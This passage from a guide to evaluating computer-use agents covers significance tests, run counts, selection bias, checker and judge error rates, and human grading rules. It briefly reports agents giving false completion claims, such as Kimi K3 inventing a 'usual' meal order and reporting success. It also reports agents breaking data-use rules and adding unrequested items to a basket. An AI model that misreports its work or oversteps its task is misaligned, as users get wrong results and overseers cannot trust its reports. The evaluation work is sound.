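The Wilcoxon signed-rank test detects such partial improvements. It takes the difference in the number of successful runs for each task, drops the zeros and ranks the rest by absolute size. If the differences on four tasks are +1, +1, −1 and +2, the first three share rank 2 and the last has rank 4. The positive ranks add up to 8 and the negative ones to 2. Four tasks are too few to establish a significant difference, but with many tasks a large imbalance between the two sums would be significant.

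The two tests can give different results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more reliable with clearer instructions, completing a net 22 more OSWorld tasks in all three runs, which was significant by McNemar's test. Its average number of successes per task rose by only 0.09, which was not significant by the Wilcoxon test. For Kimi K2.5, the net gain of 9 tasks was not significant, but the average increase of 0.14 successes per task was.

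An evaluator should choose one test before seeing the results, because running both and reporting whichever is significant raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. Neither test shows how large the difference is, so the evaluator should also report the interval.

### How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a comparison detects a real difference of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. Kotawala gives the number of tasks this takes in a paired comparison:

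$$N=\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here *σ*_D is the standard deviation of the per-task differences between the agents, and *δ* is the gap to detect. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 0.40, detecting a 6-point gap takes about 350 tasks. The 100 tasks in the example are enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

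Some common calculators make it easy to get half the number of tasks needed. If two agents have success rates of 65% and 60%, and the correlation between their results is 0.3, comparing them with one run per task requires 1,028 tasks. G*Power and the *pwr* package for R give a figure for unpaired groups, and users who adjust it for pairing by multiplying by 1 minus the correlation get 515.

#### The SWE-bench Verified repeat study

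Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied how many runs a comparison needs. They combined three models with two harnesses and ran each of the six configurations ten times at each of two temperature settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults from real projects. This produced 60,000 trajectories.

Within each group of ten identical runs, the highest and lowest scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If *σ* is this standard deviation and *Δ* is the gain to detect, each agent needs

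$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of the whole test set. At the median of 1.5 points, a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gain takes 36. The smaller gain would therefore take 36,000 task attempts for two agents. A study with one run per agent can't establish either gain.

Bjarnason and colleagues explain that they studied coding agents because coding is among the most popular fields of agent research and SWE-bench Verified is its most widely used test. These agents edit files and run commands, and automated software tests check whether they succeeded. They don't face late screenshots or missed clicks. The formula also applies to GUI agents, but evaluators need to estimate the standard deviation from their own agents and tasks. The table uses the flip rates from the previous section and assumes that both agents in a comparison are equally unstable.

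| Agent and test set | Standard deviation between runs | Runs to detect 2 points | Runs to detect 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median coding agent, 500 tasks | 1.5 points | 9 | 36 |
| GPT-5, 361 OSWorld tasks | 1.1 points | 5 | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, 361 OSWorld tasks | 1.4 points | 8 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, 100 such tasks | 2.6 points | 27 | 107 |

For a GUI test with several hundred tasks, 9 and 36 runs are reasonable first guesses, but they are probably far too few for a test with 100 tasks. Even with 36 runs, the comparison holds only for the tasks tested.

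Luck matters most when agents are compared on a single task, because no other tasks average it out. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. When they compared pairings that shared a model using only three runs of each, the weaker pairing had the higher average in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

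Telling the agents apart would take an estimated 39 to 113 runs of each, but these estimates use the largest gaps observed. Choosing the gap after seeing the data underestimates the number of runs needed. Evaluators should instead base the calculation on the smallest difference that would change their decision.

### Picking the best of many

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator chose the two agents before seeing any scores. If someone tries many configurations and publishes the best one, its score is likely to be too high, because luck usually helped it come first. This happens even when all the configurations are equally good. For that case, the table shows how far the best score would exceed the true success rate on average, if each configuration runs every task once and is as unstable as Qwen3-VL-32B.

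| Configurations tried | 361 tasks | 50 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 5.7 points |
| 20 | 2.6 points | 6.9 points |

Publishing the best of several identical runs causes the same problem. In one group in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3%, but its best run scored 25.2%.

The highest OSWorld score in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* also involved a choice of this kind. The team compared 11 mixtures of models, with four runs per task and a judge choosing among them. GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 71.6%, about four tasks ahead of Opus with Gemini 3 at 70.6%. The team then gave the winning mixture ten attempts per task on the same benchmark and reported 72.6%, just above the human score of 72.36%. Fresh attempts remove the luck of the earlier runs, but the mixture may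 still have an advantage because it happens to suit these 361 tasks. The lead over the human score is less than one task, so even a small selection effect could account for it.

Selecting the run with the highest score can also mean selecting an invalid one. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores. Evaluators should therefore inspect the winning runs especially carefully.

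Comparing many agents with one another raises the risk of false alarms. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs on average would still differ significantly at the 5% level. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. *VirtualTrialHarness* (2026), which tests agents on clinical trial procedures, planned two comparisons and therefore used a 97.5% interval for each.

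Choosing the configuration on the development set keeps selection bias out of the test score. If no unused tasks remain, the evaluator can at least rerun the two best-scoring configurations the same number of times, report both new averages, and state how many configurations were compared.

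## Automatic checkers and model judges: how often they are wrong

The statistics in the previous section treat every verdict as correct. Repeating the runs doesn't remove wrong verdicts, because a checker that rejects a valid result will usually reject it again. A wrong verdict is either a false failure (a verdict of failure on a run that did what the user asked) or a false pass (a verdict of success on a run that didn't).

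### How a checker reaches its verdict

One OSWorld task asks the agent to find a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The checker compares the new file name with a short list that includes "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, describe a run in which the agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". That name is sensible but not on the list, so the checker failed the run. A checker that compared only names would also pass a run in which the agent gave a listed name to a photo of a different mountain.

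The same study describes two other causes of false failures. In one task, the agent set Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands, but the checker recognised only a change made through the interface. In another, the agent had to add a column to a table with columns A and B. It put the new column in D, but the checker tested only column C.

Checkers for web tasks work in much the same way, but inspect answers, web addresses and page contents. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task on a copy of a classified-ads site, where the agent has to find the latest listing for a white Google Pixel phone and post a comment offering $10 less than the asking price. If the price is $260, a checker could open that listing and search the comments for "250". It would then reject the valid offer "ten dollars below your price" and accept the comment "$250 is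 too much for me".

The writer of a checker has to foresee every acceptable result and every way the task can go wrong. *OpenComputer* therefore treats checkers as software that needs testing. Each application has a Python module whose commands return parts of its state, such as bookmarks or preferences, and commands that fail their tests go back for debugging. An evaluator can test the checker for a single task on a few valid results, a few near misses and the untouched starting state.

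### How a judge reaches its verdict

A model judge can assess a run without a list of acceptable results. WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, first uses a model to extract the key requirements from the instruction. For the phone task, these would be the colour, the model, the latest listing and the offer. The judge then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those that reach a threshold. Finally, it receives the instruction, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure. WebJudge leaves out the agent's closing message because these messages often contain false claims.

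This judge would probably accept "ten dollars below your price", but it can make other mistakes. If the agent never sorted the listings by date, the judge may pass the run even though a newer phone was for sale. If the agent did sort them but the screenshot showing this fell below the threshold, the judge may fail a correct run.

Some evidence never appears on the screen. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that seemed to have exported an image from a document, although the file wasn't on the disk. The paper also compares two judges on 354 OSWorld runs. One had only screenshots, and the other could also inspect files, command output and the state of applications. The screenshot judge recognised 67% of the runs that the official checkers had passed, and the other recognised 81%, with a similar share of wrong passes. In a review of 100 cases where the two disagreed,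 the judge with more evidence was right in 63 and the screenshot judge in 31. In some of those 31, the file or application data was out of date.

### An audit of 150 failure verdicts

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The runs came from OSWorld, WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images), WorkArena (tasks in the business software ServiceNow) and AssistantBench (questions that agents answer on the open web).

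GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet separately reviewed the reasoning, actions and screenshots from every run. They classified each verdict as a genuine failure, a checker error, a broken task (one the agent had no way to complete) or unclear, and assigned a cause to each genuine failure. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models' labels differed in verdict or cause, and a random sample of 30 on which they matched. If the two groups agreed, their label was final; otherwise, a majority vote decided it. Dong and colleagues kept the models' shared label for the other 46 runs.

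They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%). Checker errors accounted for 10.7 percentage points and broken tasks for 4.7.

| Test set | Failures audited | Checker errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
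| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

In one of the WebArena errors, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the checker rejected the answer. The broken AssistantBench tasks relied on the live web. An agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

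The samples are too small to rank the five benchmarks. By the Wilson formula from the previous section, WebArena's 5 out of 23 is compatible with a true rate from 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's 0 out of 24 with a rate of up to 14%. But the kinds of error fit the way each benchmark works. WorkArena checks particular fields in business records, which leaves little room for alternative answers, whereas WebArena often compares text.

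The number of checker errors found also depends on who reviews the runs. On the 104 runs that people labelled, one human group considered 20.2% of the checker's verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%. GPT-5.5 also found 13.5% wrong, and Claude 7.7%. These runs are harder than average because they include every case on which the models disagreed. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the number of checker errors found fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

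The audit doesn't show whether benchmark scores are too low overall, because it sampled only failures. Suppose a checker reports a success rate of 60%. If 10.7% of its failures are really successes, correcting them raises the score by 4.3 points. But if more than about 7% of its passes are also wrong, the reported score is too high. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the audit of passes to later work.

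#### Better agents have a larger share of wrong failures

The 15.3% doesn't apply to other agents either. Suppose a checker rejects a tenth of all valid results and never accepts an invalid one. If an agent really succeeds on 20 of 100 tasks, the checker reports 82 failures, 2 of them wrongly. If the agent succeeds on 90, the checker reports 19 failures, 9 of them wrongly. With the best OSWorld scores now near 90%, checker errors may account for a good part of the remaining failures.

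Cui and colleagues report that OSWorld's checkers passed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 55.9% of 361 tasks. Two reviewers agreed that 34 of the roughly 159 failures, or about 21%, were really successes. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker agent that passed 22.4% of tasks, the published figures imply between 20 and 30 false failures out of 280, or roughly a tenth.

These reviewers also checked every run the checkers had passed and found no false passes. Counting the 34 runs as successes raises Claude's success rate from 55.9% to about 65%, so the original score was probably too low in this case.

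### Checkers and judges compared with experts

In *AgentRewardBench*, which covers passes as well as failures, six experts labelled 1,302 web runs by agents built on four models. A second expert also labelled one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the original label on success in 89.3% of them, so even a perfect evaluator would probably disagree with some of these labels.

Lù and colleagues report precision and recall for each evaluator. Precision is the share of the runs it passed that the experts also judged successful, and recall is the share of the runs the experts judged successful that it passed. The official checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. Of the twelve model judges, the one with the highest precision used GPT-4o and the final page's accessibility tree. Its precision was 69.8% and its recall was 83.1%.

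Because of these errors, the checkers reported about a third too few successes, and the GPT-4o judge about a fifth too many. For every 100 runs that the experts passed, the checkers correctly passed 56 and wrongly passed 11 others, for a total of 67. The judge correctly passed 83 and wrongly passed 36 others, for a total of 119.

The choice of evaluator also changed the agents' ranking. Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge on the same data. The table gives the success rates on WebArena.

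| Model behind the agent | Experts | Official checkers | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 46.2% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 44.9% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 30.3% | 14.5% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen, but the checkers scored it four points below on the same runs, so luck in the runs can't explain the difference. The checkers rejected many more of GPT-4o's valid results than of Qwen's, so adding the same correction to every agent's score would not fix the ranking.

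The expert labels are also open to dispute. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 runs that these experts had passed and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. If the experts were generally too lenient, the checkers missed fewer real successes than the 55.9% suggests.

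### Where agreement with people stands now

On Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge with OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the human verdict on 85.7% of runs, averaged over six agents. The success rates it gave the agents differed from the human ones by 3.8 points on average, but by only 0.7 points for SeeAct and by 9 for Claude Computer Use 3.7. OpenAI's Operator led that Claude agent by 5 points in the human evaluation and by 11 in WebJudge's.

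Agreement can be much lower with other runs and other graders. Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested the same version of WebJudge on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. WebJudge agreed with people on only 64% of the runs and passed 40% of those that people had failed. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a judge's published agreement rate applies to a new agent.

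Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, agreed with people on 88% of those runs and on 81% of another 140. It writes its grading criteria from the task alone, before it has any record of the run, so that the agent's actions don't influence them. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots, which exposes claims that the screen doesn't support. A separate check searches for unrequested side effects. In one run, for example, the agent put a car part in the shopping basket when the user had only asked to compare delivery options for it. Judging a run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

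Switching to a stronger model isn't enough to fix an older judge. When Rosset and colleagues switched the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, it passed fewer of the runs that people had failed (10%, down from 45%) but failed more of the runs that people had passed (44%, up from 24%).

Access to the machine seems to help more. The judge that Cui and colleagues built starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the actions, and looks at earlier screenshots if these aren't enough. If it still lacks evidence, it runs commands or operates the application itself. It agreed with people on 92.9% of Claude's OSWorld runs, compared with 84.7% for the best judge that only read the record. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage on 516 recorded results from searches, data systems and office software. Tools and access to the environment raised the average F1 score,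 which combines precision and recall, to 0.72, an increase of 0.13. That still leaves many errors. Such a judge also needs the machine in the state the agent left it in, and must not change that state while checking.

*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports the highest recent figure for agreement between a judge and human reviewers, 97.0%. Three people re-scored 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, without seeing its scores. They found that five of the accepted runs were only partly successful and 25 of the rejected runs were complete successes. The 97.0% figure weights the two groups by how often the judge accepts a run.

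| Judge | Runs | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | Online-Mind2Web, six agents | 85.7% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 64% |
| Universal Verifier | Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 88% |
| Cui and colleagues' judge | OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% |
| *CUA-Universe* judge | 16 applications | 97.0% |

Only the second and third rows are directly comparable, because the others use different tasks, agents and graders. Rosset and colleagues had people judge the Fara-7B runs first without the Universal Verifier's reasoning and then with it. After seeing the reasoning, people changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One grader had accepted a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions because the agent had set the filters correctly, but the grader had missed a cheaper car in the results. Some changes were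 clearly corrections like this one, but people may also have deferred to a confident explanation.

A judge's agreement with a checker is a poor substitute for its agreement with people. On the same OSWorld runs, Cui and colleagues' judge matched people 92.9% of the time but the checkers only 83.1% of the time, so many of its apparent errors were really the checkers'. A judge trained on checker verdicts may learn the same errors. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to judge runs from a video of the screen. The model reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2, but the checkers had labeled the 23,000 OSWorld runs in its dataset.

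### Why agreement hides bias

Agreement counts false passes and false failures together, but they have opposite effects on a success rate. Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested their judge for web tasks on 150 runs with human labels. It agreed with people on 129, or 86%. Of the other 21, 7 were false passes and 14 were false failures, so the judge's success rate was too low by

$$\frac{14-7}{150}=4.7\ \text{points}$$

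At the same 86% agreement, the measured success rate could have been anywhere from 14 points too low, if all 21 disagreements had been false failures, to 14 points too high, if all had been false passes. If 10 had been of one kind and 11 of the other, the error would have been less than one point.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues prefer a strict judge because it doesn't inflate their results. That is reasonable for a single score, but they also use the judge to compare agents, and their agent leads the next best by only 1.3 points with one model and 0.6 with another. A bias of 4.7 points doesn't affect the comparison if it is the same for every agent. But one combined sample of 150 can't show whether the bias differs between agents, and a difference of even two points could reverse their order. The estimate of the bias is also rough, with a 95% interval that runs from scores about 1 point too high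 to scores 11 points too low.

A judge that agrees with people on more runs can still give a less accurate success rate. On the 140 runs in the other test by Rosset and colleagues, the published error rates imply that people passed about 58%. The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o agreed with them on only 67% of the runs, but its false passes and false failures largely cancelled out, and it passed about 63%. The Universal Verifier agreed on 81% and had almost no false passes, but it passed only about 40%. Its strictness is useful for selecting training examples, where a false pass does the most damage, but reporting its pass rate as the agent's success rate would understate that rate by about 18 points.

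An evaluator should therefore publish the number of false passes and false failures for each agent, as well as the agreement.

### Correcting a score with an audit

To correct a success rate, people review a random sample of the passes and a random sample of the failures. Let *S* be the reported success rate, *a* the share of passes that are wrong and *b* the share of failures that are wrong. The corrected rate is

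$$S' = S(1-a) + (1-S)\,b$$

Suppose a checker reports 60%, and the audit finds that 4% of the passes and 14% of the failures are wrong. Then

$$S' = 0.60\times 0.96 + 0.40\times 0.14 = 0.576 + 0.056 = 63.2\%$$

Of every 100 runs, 2.4 change from pass to fail and 5.6 from fail to pass. Auditing only the failures would have given 60% + 5.6% = 65.6%, which is 2.4 points too high.

The audit adds its own uncertainty. If people review 100 passes and 100 failures, the standard error of the correction is

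$$\sqrt{0.60^2\times\frac{0.04\times 0.96}{100}+0.40^2\times\frac{0.14\times 0.86}{100}}\approx 1.8\ \text{points}$$

so the corrected rate lies between about 59.6% and 66.8%, before counting the error from the limited number of tasks. Two hundred reviews are not quite enough to show that the checker's score was too low. (This assumes that each reviewed run is of a different task.)

When a task is broken, for example because a CAPTCHA blocks the agent, the evaluator should remove it for every agent rather than change the failure to a pass.

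The values of *a* and *b* also have to come from the agent whose score they correct. Applying Claude's 21% rate of wrong failure verdicts to UI-TARS would add about 16 points to its score, but the real correction is between 6 and 8 points.

### Reviewing only the failures

Reviewing only failures saves work, but it can only raise a score. When two agents both have a checker score of 60% with the error rates above, and a team reviews only its own agent's failures, that agent gains 5.6 points over the other without being any better. Repeating only the failed runs creates the same bias. Reviewing the failures of both agents is fairer, but it still overstates both scores, and by different amounts if one agent has more false passes.

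The study by Dong and colleagues has this one-sided design, which suits its purpose of finding out what goes wrong in recorded failures. Using its 15.3% figure to raise an agent's score would be a mistake.

Cui and colleagues have a better case for concentrating on failures, because they had already checked all the passes. They found no errors in about 200 passes, but the true error rate among passes could still be as high as 2%, even assuming the reviewers noticed every error. The graders who changed their minds about the Fara-7B runs show how easily people accept a run that looks right. It is safer to mix passes and failures in the sample and hide the checker's verdict from the reviewers.

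The reverse design is to check only the runs a judge accepted. For *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training data for GUI agents, people reviewed 100 such runs and agreed with the judge on 87. This is a useful estimate of how many bad examples got into the data, but it can't be used to correct a success rate because nobody knows how many good runs the judge rejected.

An evaluator without time for large samples can apply both a checker and a judge to every run and have people review all the disagreements. People also need to review a random sample of the agreements, because the checker and the judge can make the same mistake. Suppose the two disagree on 45 of 300 runs, and people review those and a random 50 of the other 255. If the shared verdict is wrong in 2 of the 50, it is wrong in an estimated 10 of the 255. The evaluator has to make this estimate separately for passes and failures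 before correcting the score.

### What to leave to a checker

An automatic checker is enough when the instruction determines the result and the software stores it where a script can read it. Examples include a spreadsheet total in cell C5, a system setting, a saved file with a prescribed name and a field in a business record. The evaluator still has to test the checker and audit a sample of its verdicts, but people don't need to review every run.

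| Outcome | Who or what should decide |
| --- | --- |
| A stored value, setting, file or record that the instruction fully specifies | checker |
| A short answer with several correct wordings | checker with tested alternatives, or a judge; a person where they disagree |
| No unwanted changes elsewhere | checker that compares copies from before and after the run; a person decides whether a change matters |
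| The layout of a document, the quality of an edited image, the tone of an email | person |
| The cheapest or most suitable option on a live site | person, using screenshots from the time of the run |

When an instruction has more than one reasonable meaning, a person also has to decide which results are acceptable. For example, a script can detect that the new column is in D instead of C, but not whether the user would mind. If most reviewers accept both positions, the evaluator can update the checker to accept D as well and rescore every agent's saved files.

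For purchases, payments and messages to other people, a false pass is usually worse than a false failure. A checker can confirm that the order exists and the amount is right, but a person should review every pass and a sample of the failures, at least until the audit shows that false passes are rare for that agent.

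## Human graders: independent verdicts and broken ties

People decide the outcomes that no script can check, and their verdicts are the standard for measuring automated checkers and judges, but they don't always agree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students grade 931 recorded runs on phones, with two to four students per run. Pairs of graders agreed 88.4% of the time on average, so they disagreed in roughly one comparison in nine. Good procedure can measure this disagreement and keep it from favouring one agent, though it can't remove all of it.

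### Before the first verdict

The evaluator should write down what counts as success on each task before any agent attempts it. One Online-Mind2Web task asks for used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, with the most expensive first. OpenAI's Operator set the filter to 2001 to 2012. A lenient grader might pass this, since all the right cars are in the list. Human graders need rules as specific as those Xue and colleagues wrote for their judge model. Under those rules, Operator fails because the filter must match the requested range exactly. An agent that searches correctly and finds nothing still passes, and it doesn't need to set a filter if the page already shows every item.

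The criteria also have to state whether the agent's route matters. The same rules fail an agent that types all the requirements into a search box instead of using the filters, because a search can't guarantee that every result fits. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how desktop agents recover from mistakes, accepts any route as long as the record shows that the agent reached the required state. Either rule is defensible, but the choice affects which runs pass.

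Next, the evaluator decides how much of each run the graders see. In one task from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the agent had to create five events in a shared web calendar and invite people to them. It mistakenly opened the computer's own calendar program and created all five there. A grader who saw only the last screenshot could easily pass this run, but the full trajectory shows the agent opening the wrong program. Judge models also benefit from seeing more of the run. When Wang and colleagues gave their judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one, its accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model.

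Graders should have the full trajectory, any files the agent produced and, if possible, the machine in its final state. When the task asks a question, they also need the agent's closing message, which WebJudge leaves out. They should read it last, so that a false claim in it doesn't influence their judgement of the run.

The evaluator then hides which agent produced each run, shuffles the runs and removes any verdict from a checker or judge. Deleting the agent's name may not be enough to hide its identity. In the evaluation by Xue and colleagues, two of the six agents recorded screenshots of the whole page and the other four recorded only the visible part, so an attentive grader could have narrowed down the agent from the shape of the image. The agent's written reasoning can also reveal its identity, and graders can usually judge a run without reading that reasoning.

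Graders need practice cases before they start. Dong and colleagues used eight of their 158 runs to try out the labelling rules and left those runs out of the results. *RealGUINoise* (2026), which tests agents on interfaces with added disturbances, instructs graders to do each task themselves before judging an agent's attempt. This takes time, but it shows them what a correct result looks like and whether the task is still possible, which is especially useful on live websites.

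### Two verdicts and a third

Two graders then judge every run without talking to each other. Each gives a pass or a fail and names the steps that support it, as the graders in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* did. If they agree, their verdict is final. If they don't, a third person grades the run without seeing either verdict. It helps to give the third grader some undisputed runs as well, because someone who knows that every run is a borderline case may grade differently.

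The evaluator should keep the original votes, because the final labels don't show who disagreed. *GUITestScape* (2026), which tests agents that look for faults in Android apps, calculates agreement between graders before settling disputes. The votes also let the evaluator see whether one grader is much stricter than the others, and outsiders can check individual runs if the evaluator publishes the votes.

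### Rules for hard cases

A few situations come up again and again, so it saves argument to decide them in advance. These rules suit a strict success rate:

| Situation | Verdict | Also record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result is correct, but the agent changed something else | fail if the user has to undo the change or has lost money or data; otherwise pass | the side effect |
| The agent finished only part of the work | fail | the share of criteria it met |
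| The agent claims success, but nothing in the record supports the claim | fail | a false completion |
| The task is impossible, and the agent refuses it for the right reason | pass | the reason it gave |
| The agent reached the goal and then undid it | fail | the step at which the result was correct |

The rule on side effects is the most debatable. Lù and colleagues asked their experts both whether the agent achieved the goal and whether it did anything unnecessary that could cause harm. Under their rules, an agent that buys the right product and several irrelevant ones can be marked as both successful and having a side effect. An evaluator who records both answers can report success rates with and without such runs.

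Partial credit can make a useless result look nearly finished. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Kimi K3 had to reorder a user's usual meal from a restaurant. It never opened the order history, but put together a plausible meal, described it as the usual one and reported success. The run earned 83% of the available points for finding the restaurant and filling the basket, even though the user would have received the wrong meal.

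That study's rule on unsupported claims is worth copying. Graders ignore a statement that appears only in the agent's closing message, but they accept a command's output as sufficient evidence even if no screenshot shows the result. If the harness failed to save part of the record, the right verdict is "unclear", because the missing evidence isn't the agent's fault.

To get credit for refusing an impossible task, an agent has to name the real obstacle. Otherwise, an agent that refuses every task would get the same credit. When a CAPTCHA or a crash blocks an agent, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* counts the run as a failure, while other evaluators void the run and repeat it. Graders have to apply the evaluator's chosen rule to every agent.

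Studies also differ on how to grade a correct result that is later overwritten. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* fails such a run. In *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web tasks, graders marked whether the agent met each criterion during the run, which could give credit for a result that was later lost. The stricter rule suits a success rate better, because the user gets only what is there at the end.

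### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two graders judge 300 trajectories, with these results:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First grader passes | 150 | 24 | 174 |
| First grader fails | 12 | 114 | 126 |
| Total | 162 | 138 | 300 |

Raw agreement is the share of trajectories on which they give the same verdict, here 264 out of 300, or 88%. Some of that would happen by luck. The first grader passes 58% of the runs and the second 54%. If they gave out verdicts at random at those rates, they would agree on

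$$p_e = 0.58\times 0.54 + 0.42\times 0.46 = 50.6\%$$

of the runs. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement, *p*ₒ, goes beyond this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.88-0.506}{1-0.506}\approx 0.76$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Raw agreement is most misleading when an agent nearly always fails. Suppose two graders each pass 30 of 300 runs, but only 12 of those runs are the same. They agree on 88% of all runs because both fail 252 of them, but they agree on only a quarter of the 48 runs that at least one of them passed. Chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is only 0.33.

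Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, graders agreed on 98.6% of OpenCUA-72B's runs, with a kappa of 0.86. For Qwen3.5, agreement was lower, at 97.7%, but kappa was higher, at 0.88. OpenCUA completed only 5.1% of the tasks and Qwen3.5 completed 9.2%, so graders were more likely to agree by chance on OpenCUA's runs. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, gives the same explanation for a low kappa in its comparison of people with a judge model. It is safest to publish the four counts in the table for each agent, since readers can calculate both measures from them.

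Published figures suggest that the 88% in the example is realistic. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), a study of agents that run on the user's own machine, two researchers decided whether each of 185 runs showed any failure behaviour. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people judged whether agents had acted safely in 216 runs.

| Study | Runs with two or more graders | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
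| Dong and colleagues | 104, mostly hard cases | 85.6% | 0.59 |
| *LocalLSTC* | 185 | 87.6% | 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues | 931 | 88.4% | – |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, EvoCUA-32B | a 30% sample | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| Lù and colleagues | one agent's WebArena runs | 89.3% | – |
| *LPS-Bench* | 216 | 97.2% | – |

Graders agree much less about why a run failed than about whether it failed. In *LocalLSTC*, the two researchers chose exactly the same set of failure labels for only 63.2% of the runs. Kappa was 0.79 for the label for agents stuck in loops but 0.47 for the catch-all label "other". An evaluator who wants causes as well as verdicts should ask graders for the verdict first and report agreement on verdicts and causes separately.

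### What agreement doesn't show

High agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right. If the two graders in the worked example each made independent mistakes on 6.4% of the runs, they would disagree on 12%, as they did, and both be wrong on only about 0.4%. But graders' mistakes are rarely independent, because a run that fools one grader tends to fool the other. For example, an agent may fill in a form correctly but never press the save button, and both graders may miss this because the last screenshot looks fine. Graders also make the same mistakes when the instructions are misleading or when they all learned the rules from one person.

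Seeded cases can reveal part of this problem. The evaluator mixes in about 20 trajectories whose outcome is certain, such as correct runs with the final save removed. If both graders pass 4 of 20 unsaved files, the evaluator should correct the instructions and have the graders recheck every run that ended with a file. The seeded runs don't count towards any agent's score.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

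The two graders in the example disagree on 36 runs. Counting all 36 as failures gives a success rate of 50% (150 out of 300), and counting them all as successes gives 62%. The third grader passes 20 of them, which brings the total to 170 successes, or 56.7%. The 12-point range comes from grading alone and doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of tasks or luck in the runs.

| Method | Work for 300 runs | Main weakness |
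| --- | --- | --- |
| Third grader for disputed runs | 636 verdicts | one person's strictness can decide every dispute |
| Majority of three from the start | 900 verdicts | costs much more |
| Discussion until the two agree | 600 verdicts and 36 discussions | the more confident or senior person may prevail |
| "Unclear" category | 600 verdicts | leaves part of the score open |

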